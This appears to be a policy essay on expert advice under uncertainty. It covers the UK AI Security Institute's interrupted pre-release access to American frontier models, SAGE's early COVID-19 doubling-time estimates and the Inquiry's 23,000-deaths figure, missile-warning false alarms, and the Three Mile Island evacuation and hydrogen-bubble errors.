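Until September 2026 Anthropic had always included AISI in its pre-release testing. It then launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing it first, and made the model available only to approved American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reports that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. In the same week, though, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

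On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this the next day. An American official said that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners got the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If that was the policy, either American testers had finished testing GPT-6 Astra before AISI received it, or somebody made an exception.

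Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the reported loss of access as AISI's second blow that month.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. According to the newspaper, as cited in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied behind the scenes for the reversal. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

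Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Mythos 5.1, with 40 days between the model's launch and the news that access would return. Losing access to Mythos 5.1 also mattered most, because Anthropic had not made it available to anybody in Britain, whereas AISI could still test Opus 5.5 as an ordinary customer.

The American reason for testing first is understandable, because a government that learns of a serious weakness in its own power grid will want to repair it before telling anyone else, even an ally. But a strict order of testing can leave the second country no time to test before release. If American testers use their full 30 days and the company releases the model on day 31, British testers get it on the same day as the public.

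### A legal right or goodwill

After the autumn, many people in Westminster wanted a law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named the lack of statutory powers to access models as one of ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. In October the government proposed adding to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill the power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

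Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued on 6 December for relying on goodwill rather than law. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed a law, and that no country could pass such a law alone. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Constantin reports that officials fear even creating a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

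Byrne is right about the power, but it has limits. A company that wants British customers would have to accept British tests or leave the market. Britain is a much smaller market than the European Union, so a threat to leave would be more credible, although nobody knows whether a large developer would carry it out. A rule for models on sale in Britain wouldn't have applied to Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale there.

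Reynolds's argument has a different weakness, because AISI lost its access even without such a law. The companies may still have been willing to share their models, since OpenAI had shared one a few weeks earlier. A British legal duty might have helped a little, because a company can more easily decline a White House request if another country's law requires it to share the model. But the US government could have responded with export controls, as it did in June, and an American company would have had to obey them.

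A law can require a developer to give testers access to a model by a set date, but it also can't easily make an engineer explain late at night why a test keeps crashing. The engine makers helped in 2010 because their customers' aircraft were grounded. Parliament could create a similar incentive by requiring evidence of safety before release. The committee lists the lack of such a requirement as another gap, but the requirement would be close to the duty that Reynolds rejects.

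In September, one government asked companies to keep models from another, and neither side's remedy deals with that problem. Narayan got the access back by lobbying, but the next minister may be less persuasive, so a written agreement between London and Washington would be more dependable. Under it, both institutes could start testing on the same day, and AISI could promise to report any weakness in American systems to Washington first. That promise would address the only security concern the White House has given.

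## Estimating with poor data: SAGE in the first weeks of COVID-19

Even advisers with the right experts may have to make estimates before good data exist. In early 2020, SAGE could call on some of the world's best epidemic modellers, but they had little reliable data to put into their models. For most of March they underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing, and SAGE corrected the estimate only in the last days before the first lockdown.

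### From separate models to one statement

Teams at Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Warwick, Exeter and elsewhere built their own models and brought the results to meetings of SPI-M-O, SAGE's modelling group, which did not run one official model. According to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the teams did much of this work on their own initiative, without a commission. Angela McLean, who became a co-chair of SPI-M-O on 27 March 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that questions that came up at SAGE also became the modellers' next tasks.

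When one team's answer differed from the others', the group looked for a cause, such as a different data source or assumption. If the answer still seemed sound, SPI-M-O was supposed to lower its stated confidence in the shared estimate. The Government Office for Science, in its closing submission to the Inquiry, likened this to "real-time peer review".

The group then wrote a short consensus statement for SAGE. In SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), dated 2 March, the modellers judged it "highly likely" that the virus was already spreading steadily within the UK. After each agenda item at SAGE, the chair summed up what he thought the meeting had agreed. If participants objected, he would try again. Officials wrote the minutes within hours and very rarely circulated a draft for comment, although participants sometimes asked for a correction afterwards,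 as Stuart Wainwright told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, often went straight from SAGE to COBR and briefed ministers before the minutes were ready.

SAGE works by consensus because Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the government's response to the 2009 swine flu outbreak, recommended giving ministers a single, rounded statement of the science. Graham Medley, SPI-M-O's other co-chair, estimated that reaching agreement delayed advice by two days at most, and Hallett thought the delay worthwhile. If cases double every three days, they grow by about 60% in two days. The delay is still reasonable as long as the agreed estimate is better than what one good team could have offered two days earlier.

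### How fast the epidemic was doubling

Early in an epidemic, cases tend to grow by the same proportion each day. The number after *t* days is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

where N0 is the number of cases today and *d* is the doubling time in days. A small change in *d* makes a large difference within weeks. The table gives the number of cases as a multiple of today's.

| Doubling time | After 7 days | After 14 days | After 21 days |
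|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 2.2 | 5 | 11 |
| 5 days | 2.6 | 7 | 18 |
| 3 days | 5 | 25 | 128 |

A hospital that prepares for five times as many patients in a fortnight can't cope with 25 times as many.

In February the best evidence on the doubling time came from China. SPI-M-O's statement of 2 March put it at 4 to 6 days in Wuhan, according to a summary by POST, the British Parliament's science research office. British advisers used similar figures for almost three more weeks.

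| Date in 2020 | Who gave the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | SPI-M-O, for the early outbreak in Wuhan | 4 to 6 days |
| 16 March | SAGE, for UK cases | 5 to 6 days |
| 18 March | SAGE, for UK cases | 5 to 7 days |
| 18 March | Whitty, for London, in a paper to the prime minister | 5 to 6 days |
| 20 March | SPI-M-O, for patients in intensive care | 3 to 5 days |
| 23 March | SAGE, for patients in intensive care | 3 to 4 days |

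Boris Johnson announced the lockdown on the evening of 23 March.

Whitty's paper, extracts of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published, shows the effect of the error. London had 800 intensive care beds, and patients occupied a little over 100 of them. Going from 100 to 800 takes three doublings, so Whitty expected the beds to be full in 15 days, at the start of April. With a three-day doubling time, they would be full in nine days, on 27 March.

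Six days mattered because new restrictions would take two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions, according to SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), dated 20 March. Restrictions imposed that day might just have worked in time on Whitty's figure, but on the faster figure it was already too late to keep London within its normal capacity. SPI-M-O thought it very likely that the city would run out of beds by the end of the month whatever the government did. Whitty had also passed on SAGE's view that it would need two to three weeks to see what the existing measures had achieved. If those measures had achieved nothing and cases were doubling every three days, there would have been 25 to 128 times as many cases by then.

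#### The missing data

SAGE also underestimated the number of people already infected. On 13 March, according to the *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), its scientists realised that their data were five to seven days old and that the country had more cases than they had expected. They still thought the epidemic was on broadly the same trajectory. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the true number was several times the earlier estimate.

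Delays in data cause larger errors when an epidemic is growing quickly. A six-day-old count is half the current number if cases double every six days, but only a quarter if they double every three. Because the modellers underestimated how fast cases were growing, they also underestimated the error caused by the delay in their data.

The Government Office for Science lists the other evidence that arrived in the week before 16 March. Hospitals and family doctors reported more COVID-19 than expected. The modellers also got NHS data they had been requesting for some time, which let them work out that critical care would run out of space without urgent action. Travellers had brought the virus back to many parts of the country at once during the February school holiday, and limited testing had missed most of them. Vallance said the advisers had been "to a significant extent, flying blind".

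People agree that the data were poor but disagree about when SAGE knew the doubling time. Vallance told MPs in 2020 that the modellers had seen it fall to three days in mid-March, and that SAGE had then advised bringing in the remaining measures as soon as possible. The bloggers julesandjames quote this testimony in *Vallance vs Vallance vs SAGE* (2023) and think the documents contradict it. In another post, they argue that there is no evidence of SAGE calling for urgent and strict action from 16 March.

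Both sides seem partly right. SAGE advised further social distancing as soon as possible on 16 March, but at the same meeting it put the doubling time at 5 to 6 days, and Whitty used that figure two days later. Most likely, SAGE became alarmed on 16 March because it had found more cases than expected, and learned only later that they were also multiplying faster. If the true number of cases is four times the estimate, the epidemic is two doublings further along, which would justify urgent advice even with the wrong doubling time. It is also possible that some modellers already had the three-day figure but the group had not yet agreed on it.

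#### Could SAGE have known sooner?

At least one team estimated a shorter doubling time. In *UK predictions for SAGE*, modellers fitted a simple exponential curve to the number of confirmed cases and got a figure of less than three days. They also noticed that Imperial's influential Report 9, published on 16 March, assumed a doubling time for a country without restrictions that was close to the 5.5 to 6 days Italy had by then reached because its restrictions had slowed the spread.

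Intensive care admissions supported the faster figure, though there were good reasons to distrust it. Early case counts can grow faster than the virus is spreading within a country, because daily testing increases and infected travellers add to the total. Intensive care admissions depend much less on testing, and by 20 March they were also doubling every 3 to 5 days. Patients usually fall seriously ill a couple of weeks after infection, so those admissions reflected infections from around the beginning of March, and the epidemic had probably been growing this fast for weeks.

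Nobody could have expected SPI-M-O to settle on a doubling time of three days in early March, but it could have given a wider range, such as three to six days, and worked out the consequences of both ends. Ministers would then have known that London might have nine days or 18, and that more data on hospital admissions would show which was right.

### The reasonable worst case

Ministers had already seen a much more frightening number on 29 January, when COBR adopted a reasonable worst case of more than 800,000 deaths. By the end of February the revised figure was more than 500,000. A reasonable worst case is the worst that could realistically happen if nobody takes countermeasures. Planners use it to decide, for example, how many hospital beds and mortuary places the country might need.

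The figure comes from multiplying the expected number of infections by the share of infected people who die. SPI-M-O expected an unchecked epidemic to infect about 80% of the UK population, or roughly 54 million people. If a little under 1% of them die, the total is 500,000, and if 1.5% die, it is 800,000. Both death rates were very uncertain in early 2020 because nobody knew how many mild infections had gone uncounted.

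Ministers can easily put aside a worst case if they aren't told how likely it is. COBR still responded in January by telling departments to start planning and ordering an exercise for ministers. The Government Office for Science believes Vallance could reasonably conclude that ministers had taken the warning seriously. When he later worried that Downing Street was not engaged enough, he went to the prime minister's chief adviser and got a briefing arranged for the next working day.

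But it still seemed possible that China would contain the outbreak. Whitty pointed out that the world had seen five international public health emergencies between 2005 and 2020, and that only swine flu had threatened the UK significantly. Ministers who remembered the other four therefore had some excuse for not preparing to close schools. Hallett nevertheless found that all four of the UK's governments had failed to appreciate the danger.

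In the autumn people made the opposite mistake. Modellers produced draft worst-case scenarios for the winter, and the government used them publicly to justify the second lockdown, announced at the end of October. When fewer people died than in the scenarios, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for getting their predictions wrong. Neil Ferguson, who led Imperial's modelling, recalled that critics saw them as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

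Hallett explains that a forecast answers "what will" questions, such as how many cases there will be next week, while a scenario answers "what if" questions, such as how many people will need intensive care if the government does nothing until next month. If the government acts before then, the scenario's condition no longer holds, so a lower death toll doesn't show that the scenario was wrong.

The critics did have a point, though, because modellers can always defend a scenario that no outcome can count against. Officials therefore need to check the assumptions while there is still time, for instance by comparing the first two weeks of each scenario with actual cases. They should also avoid showing a worst case on television to win an argument about what will happen.

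### The 23,000 deaths

Hallett concluded that the government should have imposed a mandatory lockdown on 16 March instead of 23 March. In her report's executive summary, the Inquiry wrote that modelling "has established" that this would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. These figures imply a fall from roughly 48,000 deaths to 25,000.

The 48% came from Ferguson's evidence and from an Imperial paper, Knock et al. The Inquiry worked out the 23,000 itself. A rough calculation shows why one week could matter so much. Suppose infections double every *d* days until the government acts, and its measures then work equally well whenever they start. Starting a week earlier would cut deaths by 1 − 2^(−7/d), which is about 55% for a six-day doubling time and 80% for a three-day one. The 48% looks plausible by comparison, but the calculation assumes that nothing else was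 slowing the virus.

In a letter of 19 February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, Ed Humpherson, objected to how the Inquiry had presented the result. His first complaint was that the word "established" overstated the certainty of a modelled result. He said he was not questioning Hallett's conclusions about timing.

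His second point matters more. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the modellers moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The estimate therefore assumes that voluntary distancing began on 9 March and lockdown on 16 March. The Inquiry had described it as the effect of an earlier lockdown alone. That would presumably have saved fewer lives, because infections would have spread unchecked from 9 to 16 March.

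Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definite. He also said that Knock et al. had not made clear how they treated voluntary measures, and that Hallett had relied on all the evidence, of which the model was only a part. The Inquiry has since tightened its checks on statistics in summaries.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry described the same result with several degrees of confidence. The main report gave the figure as an estimate of what an earlier lockdown "could have" achieved. Hallett's chair's statement, *Module 2 Report*, used "the evidence suggests", and the press notice, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), used "modelling shows". The most certain wording was in the executive summary, which more people were likely to read than the 800 pages it summarised.

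Other critics reject the result as well as the wording. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing opponents of lockdowns, accused the Inquiry of presenting speculation as historical fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). A commentator in UnHerd (2025) cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and called a cut of almost half "simply not credible". That comparison is weak because an average over many places, some of which locked down early and others late, doesn't measure the effect of locking down a week earlier in England, where cases were doubling every few days.

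A more serious objection is that people may have changed their behaviour enough under the voluntary measures to turn the epidemic around before the lockdown of 23 March. Statisticians who refitted the Imperial model, after changing some of its assumptions about the course of the illness, found that infections were probably already falling some days before the lockdown began. They see no sound basis for using the model to estimate deaths under different lockdown dates. If they are right, an earlier order to stay at home would have had less effect than the Inquiry thought, and the timing of the voluntary measures, which were also late, would matter more.

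The figure also covers deaths only up to 1 July 2020. A smaller first wave would have left more people without immunity in the autumn, so some of the 23,000 might have died later, although others would have lived long enough to be vaccinated. The evidence supports the view that acting a week earlier would have saved many lives in the first wave, but not a number as exact as 23,000 or the claim that the lockdown alone would have saved them.

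### Did agreement hide dissent?

Hallett judged SAGE favourably overall. She thought that consensus had on balance worked well and had spared ministers from choosing between competing experts. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, told her he thought that without consensus, a prime minister faced with several opinions would have asked Whitty and Vallance which one to listen to, and would then have acted on one person's view.

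Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh and a member of SPI-M-O, was more critical. He argued that SAGE and its groups put too much weight on consensus, and that a single view steers ministers towards a narrow set of policies. He also thought that reporting the majority view could give an impression of groupthink. He knew how SPI-M-O worked, but he could judge SAGE's discussions only from outside because he never attended its meetings, as he confirmed in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Day 10 Transcript* (2023).

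Some of his colleagues had a related worry, that a few teams had too much influence. Leon Danon of the University of Bristol told the Inquiry that modellers from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated SPI-M-O, and that this made its advice less robust. HuffPost's *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy* reports similar concerns from members of the group, and blames the slow correction of the doubling time on Imperial's assumption that it was more than five days. The article also says that SPI-M-O later found better ways to average the results of different models.

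The Government Office for Science replied that nobody had shown the Inquiry "a convincing alternative" to SAGE. It said the complaints about consensus were largely a misunderstanding, because SAGE did not require anyone to suppress dissent. Participants argued freely, officials could come and listen, and Vallance and Whitty described the range of opinion when they briefed ministers. Longer minutes would have taken more time to write, and busy ministers might not have read them.

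The office is defending its own work here, but much of its defence is persuasive. The critics mostly wanted SAGE to report its disagreements better, and hardly any wanted the prime minister to hear from a dozen modellers separately, so the lack of an alternative to SAGE doesn't answer their criticism. A minister who was not at the briefing had only the minutes to go on, and Hallett herself found that they left out minority opinions and gave confidence levels only occasionally. Whitty agreed that SAGE should have stated high or low confidence more consistently from the beginning.

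The doubling time is a good test of the two positions. Some modellers had evidence for a figure of about three days, but SAGE was still using 5 to 7 days on 18 March. Peer review inside the group eventually produced the right answer, about a week later than ministers needed it. I would not call this suppression. Recording a range in the minutes sooner, with a sentence on why the teams disagreed, would have fixed most of the problem.

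The advice also came late for reasons other than the need for agreement. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he and others were unsure that such radical measures were politically acceptable. SAGE also spent time looking for the best moment to act, and Vallance later accepted that it had tried to be too precise. Timing action precisely requires knowing the doubling time precisely, because waiting five days multiplies cases by 1.8 if they double every six days and by 3.2 if they double every three.

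Ministers share the blame, especially for February. On 25 February SAGE considered a package of measures that might bring the epidemic close to a standstill, and told policymakers that more modelling was unlikely to change the assessment soon. *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (2022) concludes that the government failed at critical times to take adequate account of the evidence. That conclusion fits February and the following autumn better than mid-March, when the evidence reaching ministers was too reassuring.

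### What carries over to AI

AI institutes could copy SPI-M-O's use of separate teams. Two groups of testers could estimate a model's hacking ability independently, compare their results, and look for the cause of any difference before writing a joint statement. If they can't explain the difference, they should report both results. Edmunds's experience also suggests that testers who assume no minister would ask a company to postpone a release may not bother to find out what a postponement would achieve.

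The mathematics carries over less well to AI. Epidemiologists who know the number of cases and the doubling time can predict the next two weeks fairly well. No similar formula turns a model's score on a hacking test into a number of successful attacks. That number depends on how many criminals use the model, how skilled they already are, and how quickly their targets fix weaknesses.

AI testers also lack a surveillance series, a regular count of the same thing over time. Nobody publishes a daily count of crimes committed with AI. SAGE's data were late and incomplete, but hospital admissions exposed the error within a few weeks. If testers wrongly reassure a minister about a new model, the mistake could go unnoticed for months, and investigators of a later attack might never learn which model the attacker used.

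Testers have one advantage over epidemiologists, who can't rerun March 2020 with an earlier lockdown. A tester can give the same model the same task 20 times, with and without its safeguards, and measure the difference directly. These tests are much more informative about the model than about the people who will use it.

Governments would have to start collecting data before an emergency to have useful figures when one begins. Britain eventually got reliable infection figures from an Office for National Statistics survey that tested a sample of households, whether or not anyone felt ill. Vallance and SAGE had pushed for the survey, but it began only after the first wave had peaked. An AI institute could ask a fixed group of banks, hospitals and software companies to report every month how many attacks they had seen and how many appeared to involve AI. The early figures would be rough, since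 victims often can't tell what tools an attacker used, but they would give advisers a baseline for comparison when a new model came out.

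## Checking an alarming result before anyone acts: nuclear accidents and missile warnings

In March 2020 SAGE's figures reassured ministers for too long. Advisers can also alarm a government without good reason, and when only minutes or hours remain they have trouble telling which mistake they are making. Some of the best records of this problem come from nuclear power and weapons. In 1979 American regulators recommended an evacuation because of an unconfirmed radiation reading. In June 1980 American bomber crews started their engines twice in four days because of a faulty computer chip. In 2011 the US government told its citizens to stay 50 miles away from the Fukushima reactors, partly because its experts feared that a pool of nuclear fuel had lost its water.

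### Two kinds of sensor and three kinds of meeting

American missile warning begins with satellites that detect the heat of a burning rocket motor. Radars on the ground then look for the missile itself. Something that causes a false alarm in one system is unlikely to cause one in the other. In October 1960, a radar in Greenland reported the Moon rising over Norway as dozens of Soviet missiles, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The Moon would not have set off a satellite that detects rocket heat.

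Officers have very little time to compare the two. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile as about 30 minutes, and a missile from a submarine could arrive sooner. The satellites must be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also pick up many harmless sources of heat. To sort the alarms, the four main command posts held up to three kinds of conference, each with more senior people than the last.

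| Conference | Who took part | Number from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine; 147 about possible threats to North America |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | None, then or earlier |

The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. One was called after a radar misidentified an old rocket body that was falling out of orbit. Another was called after a Soviet submarine force launched real missiles in training. The other two were caused by faults inside NORAD's warning system.

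On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers showed a mass attack. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated one, and the system sent the simulation out across the command network, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Ten fighter aircraft took off. The tape was designed to look realistic, so officers could not dismiss the attack as implausible. They asked the radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and checked the satellite data. After six minutes without satellite confirmation, they decided there was no attack.

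The alarm of 3 June 1980 looked much less like a war. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent the crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon afterwards, a display at the Pentagon's command post also showed submarine-launched missiles.

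Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. They had three reasons, as Hart and Goldwater found from interviews:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing. SAC and the Pentagon received some of these data directly, without NORAD's processing.
- The numbers did not follow the sequence that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

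The fault was in a device that put NORAD's findings into messages. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message to check that the lines worked. The test message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the outgoing messages.

Three days later engineers ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. They succeeded, and the bomber crews started their engines again. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that engineers had changed the computer program to recognise a repeat of the error, but that the changed program did not recognise it immediately. He also mentioned a six-second false warning from the same device on 28 May.

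The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war. Brown, who was defending his own department, told Carter there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information, Time reported. The senators, who were more detached, also noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had recognised the error, and asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. Two false alarms were too little evidence to settle that question. An officer who has learned to distrust a display may be slower to believe it when it is right.

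### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, explains why officers should distrust a single alarm even from a very good sensor. If an attack has prior probability *p*, a sensor detects a real attack with probability *d*, and it gives a false alarm with probability *f*, then

P(attack given an alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

As an invented example, suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and that a missile-warning sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one. Over 100 million days, the sensor would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about 100,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms (990 of roughly 101,000) would be real.

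A second sensor of the same quality makes an alarm much easier to judge if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. It would confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks but only about 100 of the 100,000 false alarms, so about 91% of the 1,080 double alarms would be real. If the second sensor detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 10,000. Officers were in roughly this position when they looked at the direct sensor data in June 1980.

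The whole gain depends on the two sensors' errors being independent. If some of the first sensor's false alarms come from a fault in a shared component, such as a computer that processes the data from both, then both sensors give an alarm whenever that fault occurs.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that come from a shared fault | Chance of a real attack when both sensors give an alarm |
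|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| All | 1% |

Even a rare shared fault causes most of the false double alarms in the example, because independent false alarms hardly ever coincide. With no shared fault, there are 100 false double alarms. A shared fault that causes only one in a hundred of the first sensor's errors adds another 1,000. If every false alarm has a shared cause, officers learn nothing new from the second sensor.

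So in November 1979, one telephone call to a radar site was much better evidence than two agreeing displays would have been if both were showing the training tape. For the same reason, it was very useful in June 1980 that SAC received some sensor data directly, because officers could compare what went into NORAD's system with what came out of it.

### A coincidence at Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, began on Wednesday 28 March 1979. Two days later, officials at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, recommended an evacuation. *Account of the Accident*, by the commission President Carter appointed under John Kemeny, describes how they came to do so.

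At 7:10 on the Friday morning, James Floyd, a supervisor at the plant, began moving radioactive gas from one tank to another. He knew the pipes leaked and some gas would escape, but pressure in the first tank was preventing water from reaching the reactor's cooling system. He did not consult anyone else at the plant or the company that ran it. At 8:01 a helicopter crew measured a radiation dose rate of 1,200 millirems an hour 130 feet above the plant's vent.

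Meanwhile, officials at NRC headquarters near Washington had heard, wrongly, that the plant's waste gas tanks were full, which would mean that their valves might open and keep releasing gas. Lake Barrett, who had helped estimate the possible release the night before, was explaining to senior staff what it would mean when somebody asked what dose people outside the plant would receive. Barrett did a quick calculation and said 1,200 millirems an hour at ground level. Within 10 to 15 seconds, someone in the room announced that Three Mile Island had reported a reading of 1,200 millirems an hour.

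The two numbers described different things, though their match must have seemed like perfect confirmation. Barrett's was a prediction for people on the ground, and it wrongly assumed that the tanks were full. The helicopter crew had measured gas from another source, just above the vent, before it had spread. If Barrett's prediction had been right, the reading there should have been much higher than 1,200, so the match would have been a reason to doubt the prediction if anyone had known where the helicopter was.

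Officials did not confirm the reading or find out whether it came from inside or outside the site. Harold Denton, who directed reactor regulation at the NRC, told his colleague Harold Collins to notify Pennsylvania that senior staff recommended an evacuation. Collins apparently chose the distance of 10 miles downwind himself.

People closer to the plant corrected the mistake. Thomas Gerusky, who ran the state's radiation bureau, already knew about the 1,200 reading, and an NRC official at the plant reinforced his belief that nobody needed to leave. He tried to call Governor Richard Thornburgh, but the lines were busy, so he went to the governor's office. Charles Gallina, an NRC official at the site, learned of the recommendation from an upset plant employee whose wife had heard about it. He checked radiation readings inside and outside the plant and called his superiors to get the recommendation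 withdrawn. By then a county official had warned the public on the radio that an evacuation might be coming.

Shortly after 10 a.m. the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told Thornburgh that no evacuation was necessary. The error had lasted about an hour. But later that morning Hendrie said that if his own wife were pregnant he would get her out, "because we don't know what is going to happen". Thornburgh then advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. This was a reasonable compromise, because the radiation readings did not justify emptying the area but were little help in predicting what the reactor would do next.

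#### Why the regulator sent one man

During the call Thornburgh asked Hendrie for a single expert he could rely on. He had reason to want one. On Thursday afternoon Gallina had told reporters that the danger to people outside the plant was over, but a few hours later an analysis of the cooling water showed far more damage to the reactor core than he had expected. Headquarters could barely keep in touch with the officials at the site. The company had already lost the reporters' trust, and it lost more at 11 o'clock on Friday, when its vice president announced a reading of 300 to 350 millirems an hour to people who had already heard about the reading of 1,200.

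President Carter sent Denton, who arrived at about 2 p.m. with a dozen or so specialists, and a dedicated telephone system linked the site, the governor and the White House. Denton had given the mistaken order to recommend the evacuation that morning, but he could now talk to people at the reactor, question his own experts and report to the governor in person. However, the governor's office came to rely on him and stopped inviting the head of the state's emergency agency to its briefings. As a result, useful information almost stopped reaching the counties that would have had to carry out an evacuation.

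### Four estimates with the same mistake

Over the weekend, officials had a different worry, that hydrogen inside the reactor might explode. Hot steam had reacted with the metal around the fuel and produced hydrogen, which had collected in a bubble of about 1,000 cubic feet. Hydrogen needs oxygen to explode, and radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Hendrie worried that oxygen was building up inside the reactor, so on Friday night he asked Roger Mattson, another senior NRC official, to look into it.

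Mattson did what most advisers would do and asked several experts. By Saturday afternoon he had estimates from "four independent sources, all with known credentials in this field", and all of them said that the reactor was producing oxygen. They differed on how much, but put the danger several days away. By Sunday the group at headquarters had agreed on these figures:

- the bubble already contained 5% oxygen
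- the share was rising by about one percentage point a day
- the gas could burn at 5% and explode at 11%

Based on these figures, a fire was already possible and an explosion would become possible in six days, although the group did not expect the gas to ignite on its own below 900°F.

All this was wrong because hardly any oxygen was accumulating. Reactors of this type normally run with some hydrogen in their cooling water, which combines with any free oxygen to make water again. The bubble's extra hydrogen made a build-up of oxygen even less likely. Mattson later accepted that the NRC could have worked this out from what it knew on Saturday.

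His four sources came from different places but were not independent in the sense that Bayes' rule requires. Most likely they had all estimated how fast radiation splits water and had left out the reaction that re-forms it. Their agreement was good evidence about the speed of the splitting but no evidence about the re-forming.

Before Mattson started, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, had correctly told the NRC on Thursday night that no excess oxygen was forming. A colleague repeated this on Saturday evening, but Mattson said the information never reached him. The company's engineers also estimated the pressure an explosion would produce. One NRC consultant had predicted 20,000 pounds per square inch. The engineers allowed for the damping effect of steam and extra hydrogen and got 3,000 to 4,000, which earlier studies suggested the reactor could withstand.

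Denton's deputy at the plant, Victor Stello, had worked out for himself why the bubble could not explode. He and Mattson had not spoken since Friday morning. They met on Sunday in an aircraft hangar, minutes before President Carter landed. Mattson presented the view of the national laboratories and the other experts he had consulted, and Stello told him he was crazy. Mattson recalled Stello's position as "I can't prove it yet, but I don't believe it." Denton had to brief the president while his two experts openly disagreed, and he told Carter about the uncertainty.

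After Carter left to tour the plant, the NRC's team telephoned more experts, including people at the rival reactor makers Westinghouse and General Electric. By 3 p.m. Mattson was convinced that there would be no explosion. The NRC had reached the wrong answer after two days of separate work, and corrected it in two hours once the people who disagreed had to deal with each other's reasoning. Stello was outnumbered, but he could name a chemical reaction that the others had missed, and an outside expert could check that in one telephone call.

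The correction spread slowly. Shortly before 4 p.m., three NRC commissioners near Washington had not heard it and were still considering a two-mile evacuation. The NRC did not tell the public that day that it had been wrong. On Monday Denton described the earlier estimates as "too conservative", and Mattson later explained that officials had wanted to keep "some wiggle room in order to preserve credibility". That caution is understandable on the first afternoon, when the new calculations might still have changed, but many people had spent the weekend expecting an explosion. The President's Commission concluded that the accident's most serious health effect was severe mental stress.

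### Fukushima: advice without data

During the Three Mile Island accident, NRC staff could eventually talk to people inside the plant. In March 2011, NRC staff had to advise on the reactors at Fukushima, on the other side of the world, where the owner had lost electrical power and most of its instruments.

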